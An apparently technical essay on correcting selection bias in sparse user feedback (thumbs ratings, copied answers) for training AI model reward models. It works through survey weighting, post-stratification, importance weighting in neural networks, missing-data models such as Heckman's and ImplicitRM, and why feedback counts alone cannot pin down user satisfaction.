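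*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of the population. Coyne holds that this authority requires a random or representative group and, probably, the developer's consent to be bound by its decisions. People who happen to press a feedback button meet neither condition, so a developer cannot defend an assistant's behaviour as the public's choice by pointing to favourable reactions. Coyne recommends splitting feedback into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. A developer might then ask doctors whether a dose is right, users whether an answer is too long, and a sample of the public what the assistant should refuse.

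Weighting by what is at stake would count people more when an answer could do them more good or harm. That suits cases like the college-aid example, where one group had much more at stake. Standard training tends to do the opposite, even with randomly chosen users. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, in a simplified linear model, standard training gives more weight to users whose choices are less predictable, so it discounts people with strong preferences. In the paper's example, 70% of users gain 1 unit from an option and the other 30% lose much more. If the loss is 10 units, the option leaves users 2.3 units worse off on average, yet about 51% of comparisons favour it and standard training ranks it first.

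Their remedy replaces the usual training loss with one that counts only whether the model predicts the winner of each comparison, not how confidently. In simulations with digital copies of real people, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The guarantee assumes that tastes spread symmetrically around the average. That assumption fails in their own example, where the method would still choose the option that 51% of comparisons favour. To weight by stakes, a developer needs information that the choices don't contain, such as whether a request concerns medicine or a birthday card.

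The choice of target population sometimes makes little difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one statistic averaged over comparisons and again over annotators, the second time to keep prolific annotators from dominating. The two versions differed by less than one point in every category. A developer can easily run the same check and debate which weighting is fair only for questions where the results differ.

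### Caps and weights

The simplest correction is to cap how many reactions each person can contribute. With a cap of one, nearly all 50 heavy users in the example would contribute a reaction, but only about 91 of the 950 light users would, because most never react. Approval of A would fall from 70.4% to about 48%.

Dividing each reaction's weight by the number of reactions its user left has much the same effect. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use this rule as part of their method in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* and describe it as "one person, one voice". With voluntary feedback, the rule gives equal weight to each user who reacted and no weight to users who didn't.

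Inverse-activity weighting instead divides each reaction by the number of answers the user received, so a heavy user's reaction counts 1/200 and a light user's 1/10. This corrects for heavy users receiving more answers, but they are still four times as likely to react to any given answer. The weighted approval of A is 38.7%.

Inverse-propensity weighting deals with the reaction rate. Let O_j be 1 if answer j drew a reaction and 0 if it did not, y_j the opinion of that answer, and e_j the probability of a reaction. The estimated average over N answers is

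(1/N) × Σ O_j y_j / e_j.

Over many repetitions, O_j averages e_j, so the two cancel and each term averages y_j. The estimate is therefore unbiased if the probabilities are right. A heavy user's reaction has a weight of 1/0.04 = 25 because it stands for 25 answers, 24 of which drew no reaction. A light user's reaction has a weight of 100. The estimate is 55.6%, the average over answers.

To estimate the average over users, the developer also divides each weight by the number of answers that user received. The weights become 25/200 = 0.125 for a heavy user's reaction and 100/10 = 10 for a light user's, and the estimate is 32.5%.

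| Correction | Weight of a heavy user's reaction | Weight of a light user's reaction | Approval of A | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 70.4% | 495 |
| Cap of one reaction per user | 1 | 1 | 48% | 141 |
| Inverse activity | 0.005 | 0.1 | 38.7% | 138 |
| Inverse propensity (counts answers) | 25 | 100 | 55.6% | 317 |
| Inverse propensity and activity (counts users) | 0.125 | 10 | 32.5% | 105 |

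Search engineers applied this idea to implicit feedback early. People click on the top results more often partly because they see them first. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses a model of clicking to assign a propensity to each click afterwards.

Unlike a pollster, an assistant's developer can measure reaction rates directly, because its logs include the answers that drew no reaction. But it has to calculate these rates for groups of similar users. If a group's true rate is 1%, a light user who left one reaction to ten answers has a personal rate of 10%, and users who left none have a rate of zero. Weights based on personal rates reduce to the "one person, one voice" rule and again miss the silent users.

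Reweighting users is not enough when the feedback is copying, because the data doesn't show whether a user liked an answer they didn't copy. Wang and colleagues treat a copy as the result of both liking an answer and acting on it. Tests of weighting on feedback simulated this way belong with the methods for estimating missing reactions.

### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few reactions determine most of the result. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is

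(Σw)² / Σw².

With the user weights in the example, Σw is 400 × 0.125 + 95 × 10 = 1,000 and Σw² is about 9,506, so the 495 reactions are equivalent to about 105 equally weighted ones. The 400 reactions from heavy users add little precision. The standard error rises from about 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points, which is worth accepting to remove a 38-point bias.

The trade-off can be much worse when propensities are tiny. Suppose the product has another group that received 10,000 answers and reacted to one. Under answer weights, that reaction gets a weight of 10,000, a third of the total. The effective sample size drops from 317 to about 9, and that one reaction can determine the result.

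Clipping sets a maximum weight to prevent this. With a maximum of 500, the effective sample size recovers to about 276, but the group's share of the total weight falls from 34% to 2.5%, so the developer has more or less chosen to ignore the group. In the original example, clipping does more harm than good. Limiting each reaction to at most 20 times the weight of any other reduces the standard error only from 4.5 to 3.9 points, but moves the estimate from 32.5% to 38.7%.

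A gentler rule takes the square root of each weight. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) note in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that earlier work on unbalanced data found square-root weights robust in practice. Here, square-root weights would give 46% approval and an effective sample size of 195. Neither clipping nor taking square roots corresponds to a target population anyone would defend in its own right, so a developer should also report the estimate from the original weights.

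### Post-stratification and the Xbox polls

Post-stratification reaches similar results from the other direction. The developer divides the target population into cells, estimates opinion in each cell, and averages the estimates using the cells' known sizes:

estimate = Σ N_j ŷ_j / Σ N_j,

where N_j is the number of people in cell j and ŷ_j the estimated opinion there. With heavy and light users as the only cells, this gives the same 32.5% as counting users. The developer needs no propensities, only cell sizes, which it knows for its own users and can take from a census or a large survey for the public.

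Combining fifty countries, four types of plan, five levels of activity, ten kinds of task and ten languages gives 100,000 cells, most of which would contain no reactions. Raking avoids this problem because it needs only the population totals for each characteristic. It adjusts the weights to match the population's mix of countries, then its mix of plans, and so on, repeating until all the totals fit. The weighted data can then have the right share of students and the right share of Brazilians but the wrong share of Brazilian students. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) presents a method that matches the totals for single characteristics tightly and those for combinations more loosely. The paper revisits the 2016 US election, when many state polls picked the wrong winner, particularly in the Upper Midwest, and finds that the method brought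 meaningful gains on a large survey of voters.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification is another way to deal with sparse cells. A regression estimates an effect for each characteristic instead of averaging the few responses in a cell. It pulls the effects of rare categories towards the average, so the estimate for a cell with few people relies partly on data from similar cells. The researcher then weights the cell estimates by population as before.

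Its best-known success is a poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console before the 2012 US presidential election. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. The paper divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, and took the cell sizes from 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, its estimate of Barack Obama's support was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points.

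The poll also limited each person to one response a day. Even so, more than 30,000 people completed five or more polls.

The success depended heavily on party, ideology and past vote, which strongly predict how someone will vote. A young male gamer who voted for Obama in 2008 probably resembles other young Obama voters in his choice for 2012, whether or not he owns a console. Assistant developers have no comparable predictor of whether someone wants short answers. Age and gender are weak substitutes, and the best candidates are probably past behaviour, such as style settings or earlier requests to shorten an answer. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) advises adjusting for every variable that affects who responds. For an assistant, the first of these is how often a person uses it.

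Regular adjustment also helps compare versions over time. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that events in the 2012 campaign changed the mix of people who answered polls more than they changed how people intended to vote. Similarly, complaints could rise after an update to an assistant because annoyed users become more vocal, even if the share of users who are annoyed stays the same.

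### When weights cannot repair the data

All these methods require that every type of user has some chance of reacting and that, among users of the same type, whether someone reacts is unrelated to their opinion.

People who have opted out of training violate the first condition, because their propensity is zero and no finite weight can represent them. A developer can at least detect this problem, because it knows which kinds of users have left no usable reactions.

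A breach of the second condition is harder to see. Suppose that 300 of the 950 light users leave without reacting, and only 5% of them prefer A. If 30% of all light users prefer A, as before, then 285 do, of whom 15 have left. That leaves 270 of the remaining 650, or 41.5%. The developer weights the remaining light users up to represent all 950 and gets

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 41.5% = 43%,

not 32.5%. The departed users look exactly like the others in the developer's records, so no adjustment for known characteristics would correct the figure.

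Weighting still helps here, because the unweighted figure would be about 73%. The developer also makes the right choice, but only by luck. If 410 light users with the same views had left, the weighted estimate would exceed 50% and the developer would choose A.

The second condition also fails when satisfied and dissatisfied users react at different rates, as they usually seem to, judging by the earlier comparison of corrections, copies and thumbs. Dividing users into finer types can reduce the problem. For example, a developer could separate people who left after one answer from those who stayed, but only if some of those who left reacted before leaving.

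### Do weights change what large networks learn?

The calculations so far assume that doubling a reaction's weight doubles its influence on the trained model. That assumption can fail for large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images labelled as dogs had no clear relationship to the weights.

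Weighting loses its effect as a large network trains because weights matter only when a model has to trade one error against another. A small model that cannot fit all the data gives up accuracy on the examples with the lowest weights, but a large network can eventually fit every training example. Further training only makes it more confident, and for the simpler networks that theorists have analysed, the final boundary between classes depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of this, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading effect.

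The result also held for text when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a Google language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, though developers typically train BERT for three or four. Developers usually train reward models for only a few passes too, so weights on users should have much of their intended effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show why the early stage of training differs. In their experiment, some handwritten digits had ten times as many examples as others. Without weights, the network learned to separate the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned both at a similar pace and had mostly learned them by step 70.

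Weights can have little effect on a large network even when users disagree. If one person wanted A and another wanted B in the same situation, no model could satisfy both, and the weights would affect which one it favoured. But each real conversation is different, so a large network can memorise who said what. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of their labels at random, the network fitted the errors as well and the weights still made little difference.

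Dropping examples was more reliable than weighting them. Removing part of one class changed the network's predictions, and weighting the remainder back up did not undo the change. That favours caps and sampling over weights for long training runs. In the example, a developer could keep all 95 reactions from light users and a random five from heavy users, matching each group's share of the user base. Discarding the other 395 reactions loses little, because the 100 equally weighted reactions that remain compare with an effective sample size of 105 under weighting.

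Weighting can still beat dropping data if the developer freezes most of the network and retrains only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this case for two classes and found that the right weights are larger than the usual ratio of class sizes. If the rare class makes up a share π of the data, and δ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

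(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ / (2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight is 7, compared with 4 under the usual rule. When δ reaches 2π, no finite weight is enough. The formula assumes a squared loss and data with a bell-shaped distribution, though the same trend appeared with photographs of faces.

Other researchers have changed the training method. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that a different family of loss functions responds to weights even when the model can fit all the data. *Accelerated Convergence for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) proposes sampling examples with probability proportional to their weight instead of multiplying each loss by the weight. The main gain is faster learning from biased clicks, since repeating an example many times is equivalent to giving it a large weight.

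Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and may not apply to reward models, which predict preferences. A developer can test whether it does by training one reward model with user weights and one without, then comparing their scores on the same pairs of answers after each pass through the training data.

### Proportional and group-robust methods

Even when the data represent the right people, standard training may still produce only the answers the majority prefers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues propose in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) that an assistant should give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people rank an answer first, but they set an upper limit. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every alternative, so the share of people who rank it first cannot exceed the share who prefer it to any one alternative.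 The lowest of those shares is the upper limit, and the method gives each answer a probability proportional to it.

In an invented example, 50% of people like short answers best, 30% medium and 20% long. Fans of short answers and fans of long answers both put medium second, while fans of medium answers put short second. Each length's worst result in a head-to-head comparison is then 50% for short, 50% for medium and 20% for long. Dividing these by their sum, 1.2, gives probabilities of 42%, 42% and 17%. Each group gets at least 83% (1/1.2) of its proportional share, and the developer does not need to know who belongs to which group.

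Proportional choices are somewhat less popular overall. On film rankings from 1,297 people, the method's choices beat random ones 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training, but standard training gave some people's favourite film no chance of being chosen. With a small language model, the method helped more when users differed over style than when they differed in expertise. When they differed over style, the worst-served group got 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under a standard method, and the overall win rate barely fell. When they differed in expertise, that group got 14% with the method and 13% with the standard one.

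Kim and colleagues assume that the comparisons come from the whole population, so the developer has to weight the comparisons before applying their method. Given the raw reactions in the example, the method would choose A 70.4% of the time, which is less than the 85% under standard training with β = 0.5 but more than double the 32.5% that users would want. The method limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, but not how much it can gain by reacting more often, because extra reactions increase the group's apparent size.

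Group-robust methods use group labels to try to protect the worst-served group, a version of the worst-case objective described earlier. Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) is an influential example, and *TPO* (2026) pursues a similar aim with several levels of protection. According to *STaR-DRO* (2026), preference data often contain so few observations per group that reweighting can amplify noise, so the method limits how far any group's weight can rise. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses general-purpose reward models to reduce the influence of undesirable answers in a minority's data. This might also remove some of what distinguishes the minority, since those reward models learned mostly from other people.

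*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each answer's score with the usual scores of its own preference group instead of using weights. If light users usually give answers 0.2, an answer they give 0.4 counts as a success, even though heavy users routinely give 0.8. This prevents one group's scoring scale from dominating another's, but someone still has to decide how often each group appears in training.

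Sana and colleagues ran the most direct test of reweighting people. They used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters in PRISM, a dataset that records both preferences and demographics. Their method borrows from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers draw members by lottery subject to quotas. In one version, they drew a panel of 145 raters that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, and trained only on the panel's 5,737 comparisons. In the other, they kept all the raters and weighted each by the chance of being drawn, regardless of how many comparisons that rater had made.

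They trained Llama 3.1 8B each way and had GPT-5.2 rank the answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults helped write. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6–53.4%), and the panel model beat it 61.8% of the time.

Better representation cannot easily explain why the panel reached 61.8% and weighting only 52.0%, because the weighted objective equals the average of the panel objective over all possible panels. The researchers trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of updates, so training used each panel comparison about 20 times but each comparison in the full dataset only twice. Shortening the panel's training to offset this narrowed the gaps slightly without changing the order. The 52.0% therefore better indicates the effect of weighting alone, which was small.

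The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Of its 145 members, 56 took part from the United States and 27 from the United Kingdom. A British retiree can count toward the quotas for age, religion and education without sharing an American retiree's views on what an assistant should say about guns or healthcare.

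## Estimating the reactions that are missing

Reweighting can't correct for users who stay silent because of what they thought of the answer. Other methods model why a reaction is missing and use that model to estimate what the silent users thought. They need an assumption about why users stay silent, and the reactions alone can't confirm it.

### Earlier models of missing data

Economists encountered this problem in wage data. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, wanted to estimate what determines women's wages, but surveys record wages only for women who have jobs. Whether a woman takes a job depends partly on the wage she could get, so working women are not a random sample of all women.

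Heckman's method uses two equations. The first predicts who has a job, using data on everyone in the survey. The second predicts wages among those who have one, with an added correction:

average among observed cases = average for everyone + ρ × σ × λ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the unmeasured causes of the outcome, and ρ is their correlation with the unmeasured causes of appearing in the data. The term λ comes from the first equation. It is zero for cases that are certain to appear and grows as the chance of appearing falls.

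Suppose satisfaction with an assistant's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and its unmeasured causes have a correlation of −0.3 with those of reacting. For a kind of answer that draws reactions 4% of the time, λ is 2.15, so the people who react are on average 0.65 standard deviations less satisfied than everyone who got such an answer. At a reaction rate of 1%, λ is 2.67 and the gap is 0.80. Two equally good kinds of answer would therefore appear to differ in quality if people reacted to one less often.

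Selection can also make irrelevant facts look important. Heckman notes that having children may appear to affect women's wages when it only affects whether they work. In an assistant's data, using a phone might appear to improve the answers because typing a complaint on one is tedious.

The correction assumes that the unmeasured causes follow a joint normal distribution. It depends entirely on that assumption unless the developer has a variable that changes whether people react but not what they think of the answer. Such a variable makes the correction more trustworthy, and a developer could create one by making the feedback button more prominent for randomly chosen users.

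Doubly robust estimation combines a propensity model with a second model that predicts the missing opinions. In the notation of the previous section, where O_j is 1 if answer j drew a reaction, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ [ŷ_j + O_j (y_j − ŷ_j) / e_j],

where ŷ_j is the predicted opinion. The method starts from the predictions and corrects them by the errors it finds among the answers that drew reactions, with the usual inverse-propensity weights. It needs only one of the two models to be right. In the example with 1,000 users, suppose the developer predicts 50% approval of A for everyone, which is wrong, but knows the propensities. The estimate is still 55.6%, the true average over answers. If the developer instead predicts each group's approval correctly but assumes that everyone reacts 2.5% of the time, the errors average out to zero and the estimate is again 55.6%.

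This protection doesn't cover people who stay silent because of their opinion. If satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same type react at different rates, a developer who ignores the difference will usually get both models wrong.

Recommender systems have the same difficulty, since people tend to rate films they expected to like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) allows the chance that someone rates a film to depend on known characteristics, on hidden ones such as a friend's recommendation, and on the rating itself. It offers two ways to estimate that chance. One lets the chance depend on the rating but needs a sample of ratings collected at random. The other works without such a sample by relying on known characteristics.

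### Copies as satisfaction times activity

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, applies these ideas to reward models. It starts from the fact that copying a response is good evidence of satisfaction, while not copying it is weak evidence of anything. Medical records have the same structure, because a patient with a diabetes diagnosis almost certainly has diabetes, but a patient without one may have it too. Machine-learning researchers call learning from such data positive-unlabelled learning.

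Wang and colleagues assume that a user copies an answer only if the user is both satisfied and "active", meaning inclined to act on a good answer. These two conditions divide users into four groups. The table shows the size of each group in two imaginary products where users copy 20% of answers.

| Group | Copies the answer? | 80% satisfied, 25% active | 40% satisfied, 50% active |
|---|---|---|---|
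| Satisfied and active | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Satisfied and passive | No | 60% | 20% |
| Dissatisfied and active | No | 5% | 30% |
| Dissatisfied and passive | No | 15% | 30% |

A developer can identify the first group, but the other three look the same in the log. ImplicitRM uses four steps to estimate how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each of them.

1. A language model, which stays fixed, converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
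2. One small neural network uses those numbers to estimate s, the chance that the user is satisfied. Another estimates a, the chance that the user is active. This second figure is the propensity to copy a satisfactory answer.
3. The method computes the group probabilities for each uncopied answer. The chance that its reader was satisfied but passive is s(1 − a) / (1 − sa). With s = 0.8 and a = 0.25, this is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%.
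4. The satisfaction network trains on these probabilities. A copied answer counts as a full success, and an uncopied one in this example counts as 75% of a success and 25% of a failure. The propensity network trains in the same way on the chance that the user was active.

The method then repeats from the second step with the updated networks. After training, the satisfaction network serves as the reward model. Unlike a naive model, it does not count every uncopied answer as a complete failure.

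### Results on simulated copies

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated copies because they had no real ones. They used three public datasets in which people or GPT-4 had scored answers: HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which cover general quality, and PKU-SafeRLHF, for which they used the severity of any harm. They split each dataset's answers into good and bad at the median score, simulated copies of some of the good ones, and hid the scores during training. They then measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model's scores explain.

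| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM with the propensity network frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM with no satisfied-but-passive group | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The method improves greatly on the naive method but only modestly on the best earlier one. A rival method, SelectMix, had lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Doubly robust estimation did worse than the naive method on two of the three datasets, probably because Wang and colleagues had to adapt it by counting uncopied answers as failures. The gains over the naive method did not depend on the default language model, which was already a reward model. With Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, in its place, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF still rose from 0.48 to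 0.75.

R² exaggerates the practical gain. Suppose half of all answers are good and users copy half of the good ones. A naive model that scored every good answer 0.5 and every bad one 0 would rank them perfectly, which is what mainly matters for training. Yet its R² would be only 0.5, because its scores for good answers would be too low. This is probably part of the reason the naive method looked worst when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 lower than ImplicitRM's when users copied 10% of good answers, but only about 0.10 lower when they copied 90%.

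The simulation also leaves out the problem that motivates the method. Wang and colleagues point out that people copy factual answers more readily than conversational ones. In their simulated data, however, nobody copies a bad answer, and every good answer in a dataset has the same chance of being copied. The drop in R² when they froze the propensity network therefore doesn't show that the method can learn how copying differs between kinds of task. Freezing the network at a poor value would lower R² even if the right value were the same for every answer.

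The downstream tests are better evidence about ranking. Wang and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two assistants, with a method that compares four answers to the same prompt. Another model then judged whether the assistants' replies to harmful requests were safe. On the HarmBench test, 84% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies were safe with the naive reward model, 90% with SelectMix and 93% with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, the figures were 77%, 84% and 88%. The three methods came in the same order for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

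An assistant that refused every request would score 100% on these tests, and the paper does not measure whether the trained assistants also refused harmless requests. The simulated users copy only the less harmful answers, whereas a real user who asks for malware and gets it is likely to copy it. Training on such copies could make an assistant less safe, even with a perfect estimate of who was satisfied.

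### Why the copy rate does not determine satisfaction

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get if they knew every user's satisfaction. The proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities are correct, which is a demanding condition because someone who knew those probabilities would already know how many silent users were satisfied.

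The feedback rate in the log is the product of satisfaction and propensity, an identity that *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives for positive-unlabelled data in general. The log alone can't separate the two factors. A 20% copy rate is equally consistent with 80% satisfaction and 25% propensity, or with 40% satisfaction and 50% propensity, and a larger log would only measure the 20% more precisely.

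Repeating ImplicitRM's steps would not identify the true satisfaction rate, because the result depends on the starting estimates. Suppose the networks initially estimate that 80% of users are satisfied and 25% are active. The 20% of answers that users copied count as successes, and the other 80% count as 75% successful, so the updated satisfaction estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. If the initial estimates are instead 40% and 50%, an uncopied answer has a 25% chance of having satisfied its reader, and the update gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. The propensity estimates also stay at 25% and 50%, respectively.

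This error can bias a reward model if it differs between kinds of answer. Users might copy 20% of both drafts and code samples even if the drafts satisfy 80% of users and the code satisfies 40%, or the reverse.

*A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that researchers on recommender systems had rarely discussed whether their data could determine the quantity they wanted to estimate. When data are missing not at random, they usually can't determine it, except in some special cases that each require an added assumption.

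Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, use an alternating method much like ImplicitRM's and call the underlying problem "ill-defined". They point out that a model can fit the data perfectly by setting the propensity to 1 everywhere, which would mean everyone who likes an answer copies it. To avoid this, they assume the propensity depends on only a few known characteristics. They also look for cases that are certainly positive. In their example, a web page with a "buy" button is certainly commercial, so the share of such pages that people labelled commercial gives the propensity.

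An assistant's developer might do the same with code that passes the user's own tests. If users copy half of that code, and copy other good code at the same rate, the propensity for code is 50%. If they copy 20% of all code answers, that would mean 40% of those answers satisfy them. It is hard to think of an equally certain sign of success for advice about a difficult colleague.

In another special case, satisfaction and propensity both follow a logistic curve, a standard S-shape, in the measured characteristics. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that the two factors can then be separated, which they call "clearly impossible in general". Even then, a developer can't tell from the data which curve is which. If the developer swapped them, the "reward model" would score how likely people are to copy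 an answer they like, and the assistant would learn to write answers that are easy to paste. To tell the curves apart, Furmańczyk and colleagues assume which one has the larger coefficients.

ImplicitRM adds no restriction of this kind. Both of its networks take the same numbers as input, and either could in principle learn what the other is meant to learn. The networks' starting values and what the language model has already learned about quality may lead training to a sensible answer, as they seem to have done in the experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

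### Estimating quality from thumbs ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco address the same problem for explicit feedback in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They want to estimate what share of an assistant's answers satisfy users. Unlike copying an answer, a thumbs-down directly records dissatisfaction.

They also simulated the selection. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, which made the true quality 62%. An algorithm grouped the prompts into 18 topics. In each topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users left a thumbs-up, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to react. About 17% of answers drew a rating, a much higher share than in the products discussed earlier.

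The researchers dropped the 49% of answers that the algorithm could not place in any topic, arguing that answers in sparse areas would not support a reliable estimate. In a real product, dropping such answers would remove the most unusual requests, so the result would describe only common ones.

The researchers fitted several hierarchical Bayesian models, then post-stratified by topic. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a distribution that represents what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it. A hierarchical model pulls the estimates for topics with little data towards the overall average, like the multilevel regression described earlier.

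| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 26% | |
| Inverse-propensity weighting by topic | 38% | |
| Satisfied and dissatisfied users in a topic react equally often | 36% | 33–40% |
| They differ, by the same amount in every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| They differ by topic, with weak priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| They differ by topic, with informative priors | 55% | 38–72% |

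Weighting by topic removes only a third of the error because it corrects for some topics drawing more ratings, but not for dissatisfied users rating more often within a topic. The estimate in the fourth row is badly wrong despite its narrow interval, because the model assumes a pattern that the simulated users did not follow. Only the last model's interval includes the true value.

### Two counts and three unknowns

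The weak-prior model fails because the data contain too few facts about each topic. Suppose a topic has 1,000 answers, with 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. The developer wants to know the share of satisfied users, q, but also doesn't know how often satisfied users react, r_up, or how often dissatisfied users react, r_down. The two counts give two equations:

q × r_up = 0.03 and (1 − q) × r_down = 0.07.

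Many combinations satisfy both exactly.

| True quality | Satisfied users who react | Dissatisfied users who react |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 5% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 4% | 28% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 70% |

A million answers with the same proportions would leave every row of this table standing. Morandi and Viswanathan supply the missing fact through priors on how people react. The first centres r_up on 7%. The second centres the ratio r_down / r_up on 2.5, with most of its weight between 1.4 and 4.6. The earlier formula for good and bad reactions, rearranged, shows what the ratio does:

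q / (1 − q) = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (r_down / r_up).

For the topic above, a ratio of 1.4 gives an estimated quality of 38%, 2.5 gives 52%, and 4.6 gives 66%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the ratio the analyst supplies.

The priors in the experiment were close to the truth. The simulator drew satisfied users' reaction rates evenly from 2% to 12%, an average of exactly 7%, and dissatisfied users were typically about 3 times as likely to react. The researchers tested other ratios but did not vary the 2–12% range. When dissatisfied users could be up to 30 times as likely to react, the model was off by 13 points and the plain average by 43. When both kinds of user reacted equally often, the model was also off by 13 points, but the plain average was off by less than 3, so the correction made the estimate worse.

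In 50 further simulations, the model's 95% interval always contained the true quality. But the typical interval was 40 points wide, too wide to tell a mediocre assistant from a good one.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can estimate its own priors from its dashboard. But the dashboard shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down per answer, and converting those into reaction rates requires a guess about quality. They suggest assuming 50%, which makes r_up twice the thumbs-up rate and sets the ratio r_down / r_up to thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up. Substituting that ratio into the formula above always gives a quality of 50%, whatever the counts. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess, and that a company would set them only once. Later changes in the counts would then change the estimate, which could help track a product over time, although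 the starting estimate would still depend largely on the guess.

Checking how well a model predicts the rating counts would not reveal that the model is wrong either. The model that assumed equal reaction rates predicted the counts almost as well as the one with informative priors, but its estimate of quality was off by 26 points, compared with 8 for the other model.

The paper also cites a real deployment in which the ratings suggested a quality of 34% and the "true" quality was 83%. The figures come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication (a disclosure meant to stop others from patenting an idea). They are best treated as a company's own figures. The paper describes the 83% as "recovered", which suggests that a correction produced it, and does not explain how anyone checked it. If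 a single ratio applied throughout, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to react as satisfied ones to produce this gap. That is possible, but well above the 1.5 to 6 times that the paper gives for other industries.

### Missing users in both studies

Neither study models individual users. ImplicitRM uses only the prompt and the answer, and the Cisco model uses only the topic. If heavy users supply most of the reactions within a topic, both methods will treat those reactions as typical of everyone who asks about it. Both also count answers, so in the example with 1,000 users even a perfect version would report 55.6% approval of A instead of the 32.5% found by counting people.

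In both simulations, all users agree on whether each answer is good or bad. The simulations therefore leave out the disagreement between users that makes selection matter for tone and length. A more realistic test would give each simulated user their own tastes, level of activity and tendency to complain, let these traits be related, and check whether the method recovers the average over users.

### Bounds without a model of silence

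A developer can also calculate the lowest and highest possible approval without guessing what silent users think. In the earlier example where 300 light users leave without reacting, 310 of the remaining 700 people prefer A (40 heavy users and 270 light ones). If none of the 300 who left prefer A, approval is 310 out of 1,000, or 31%. If all of them do, it is 610 out of 1,000, or 61%.

The true figure of 32.5% lies inside this range. The range requires no assumption about the people who left, but it assumes that the developer has correctly estimated the opinions of those who stayed. It is 30 points wide because 30% of the population is missing, and more data about the other 700 people would not narrow it.

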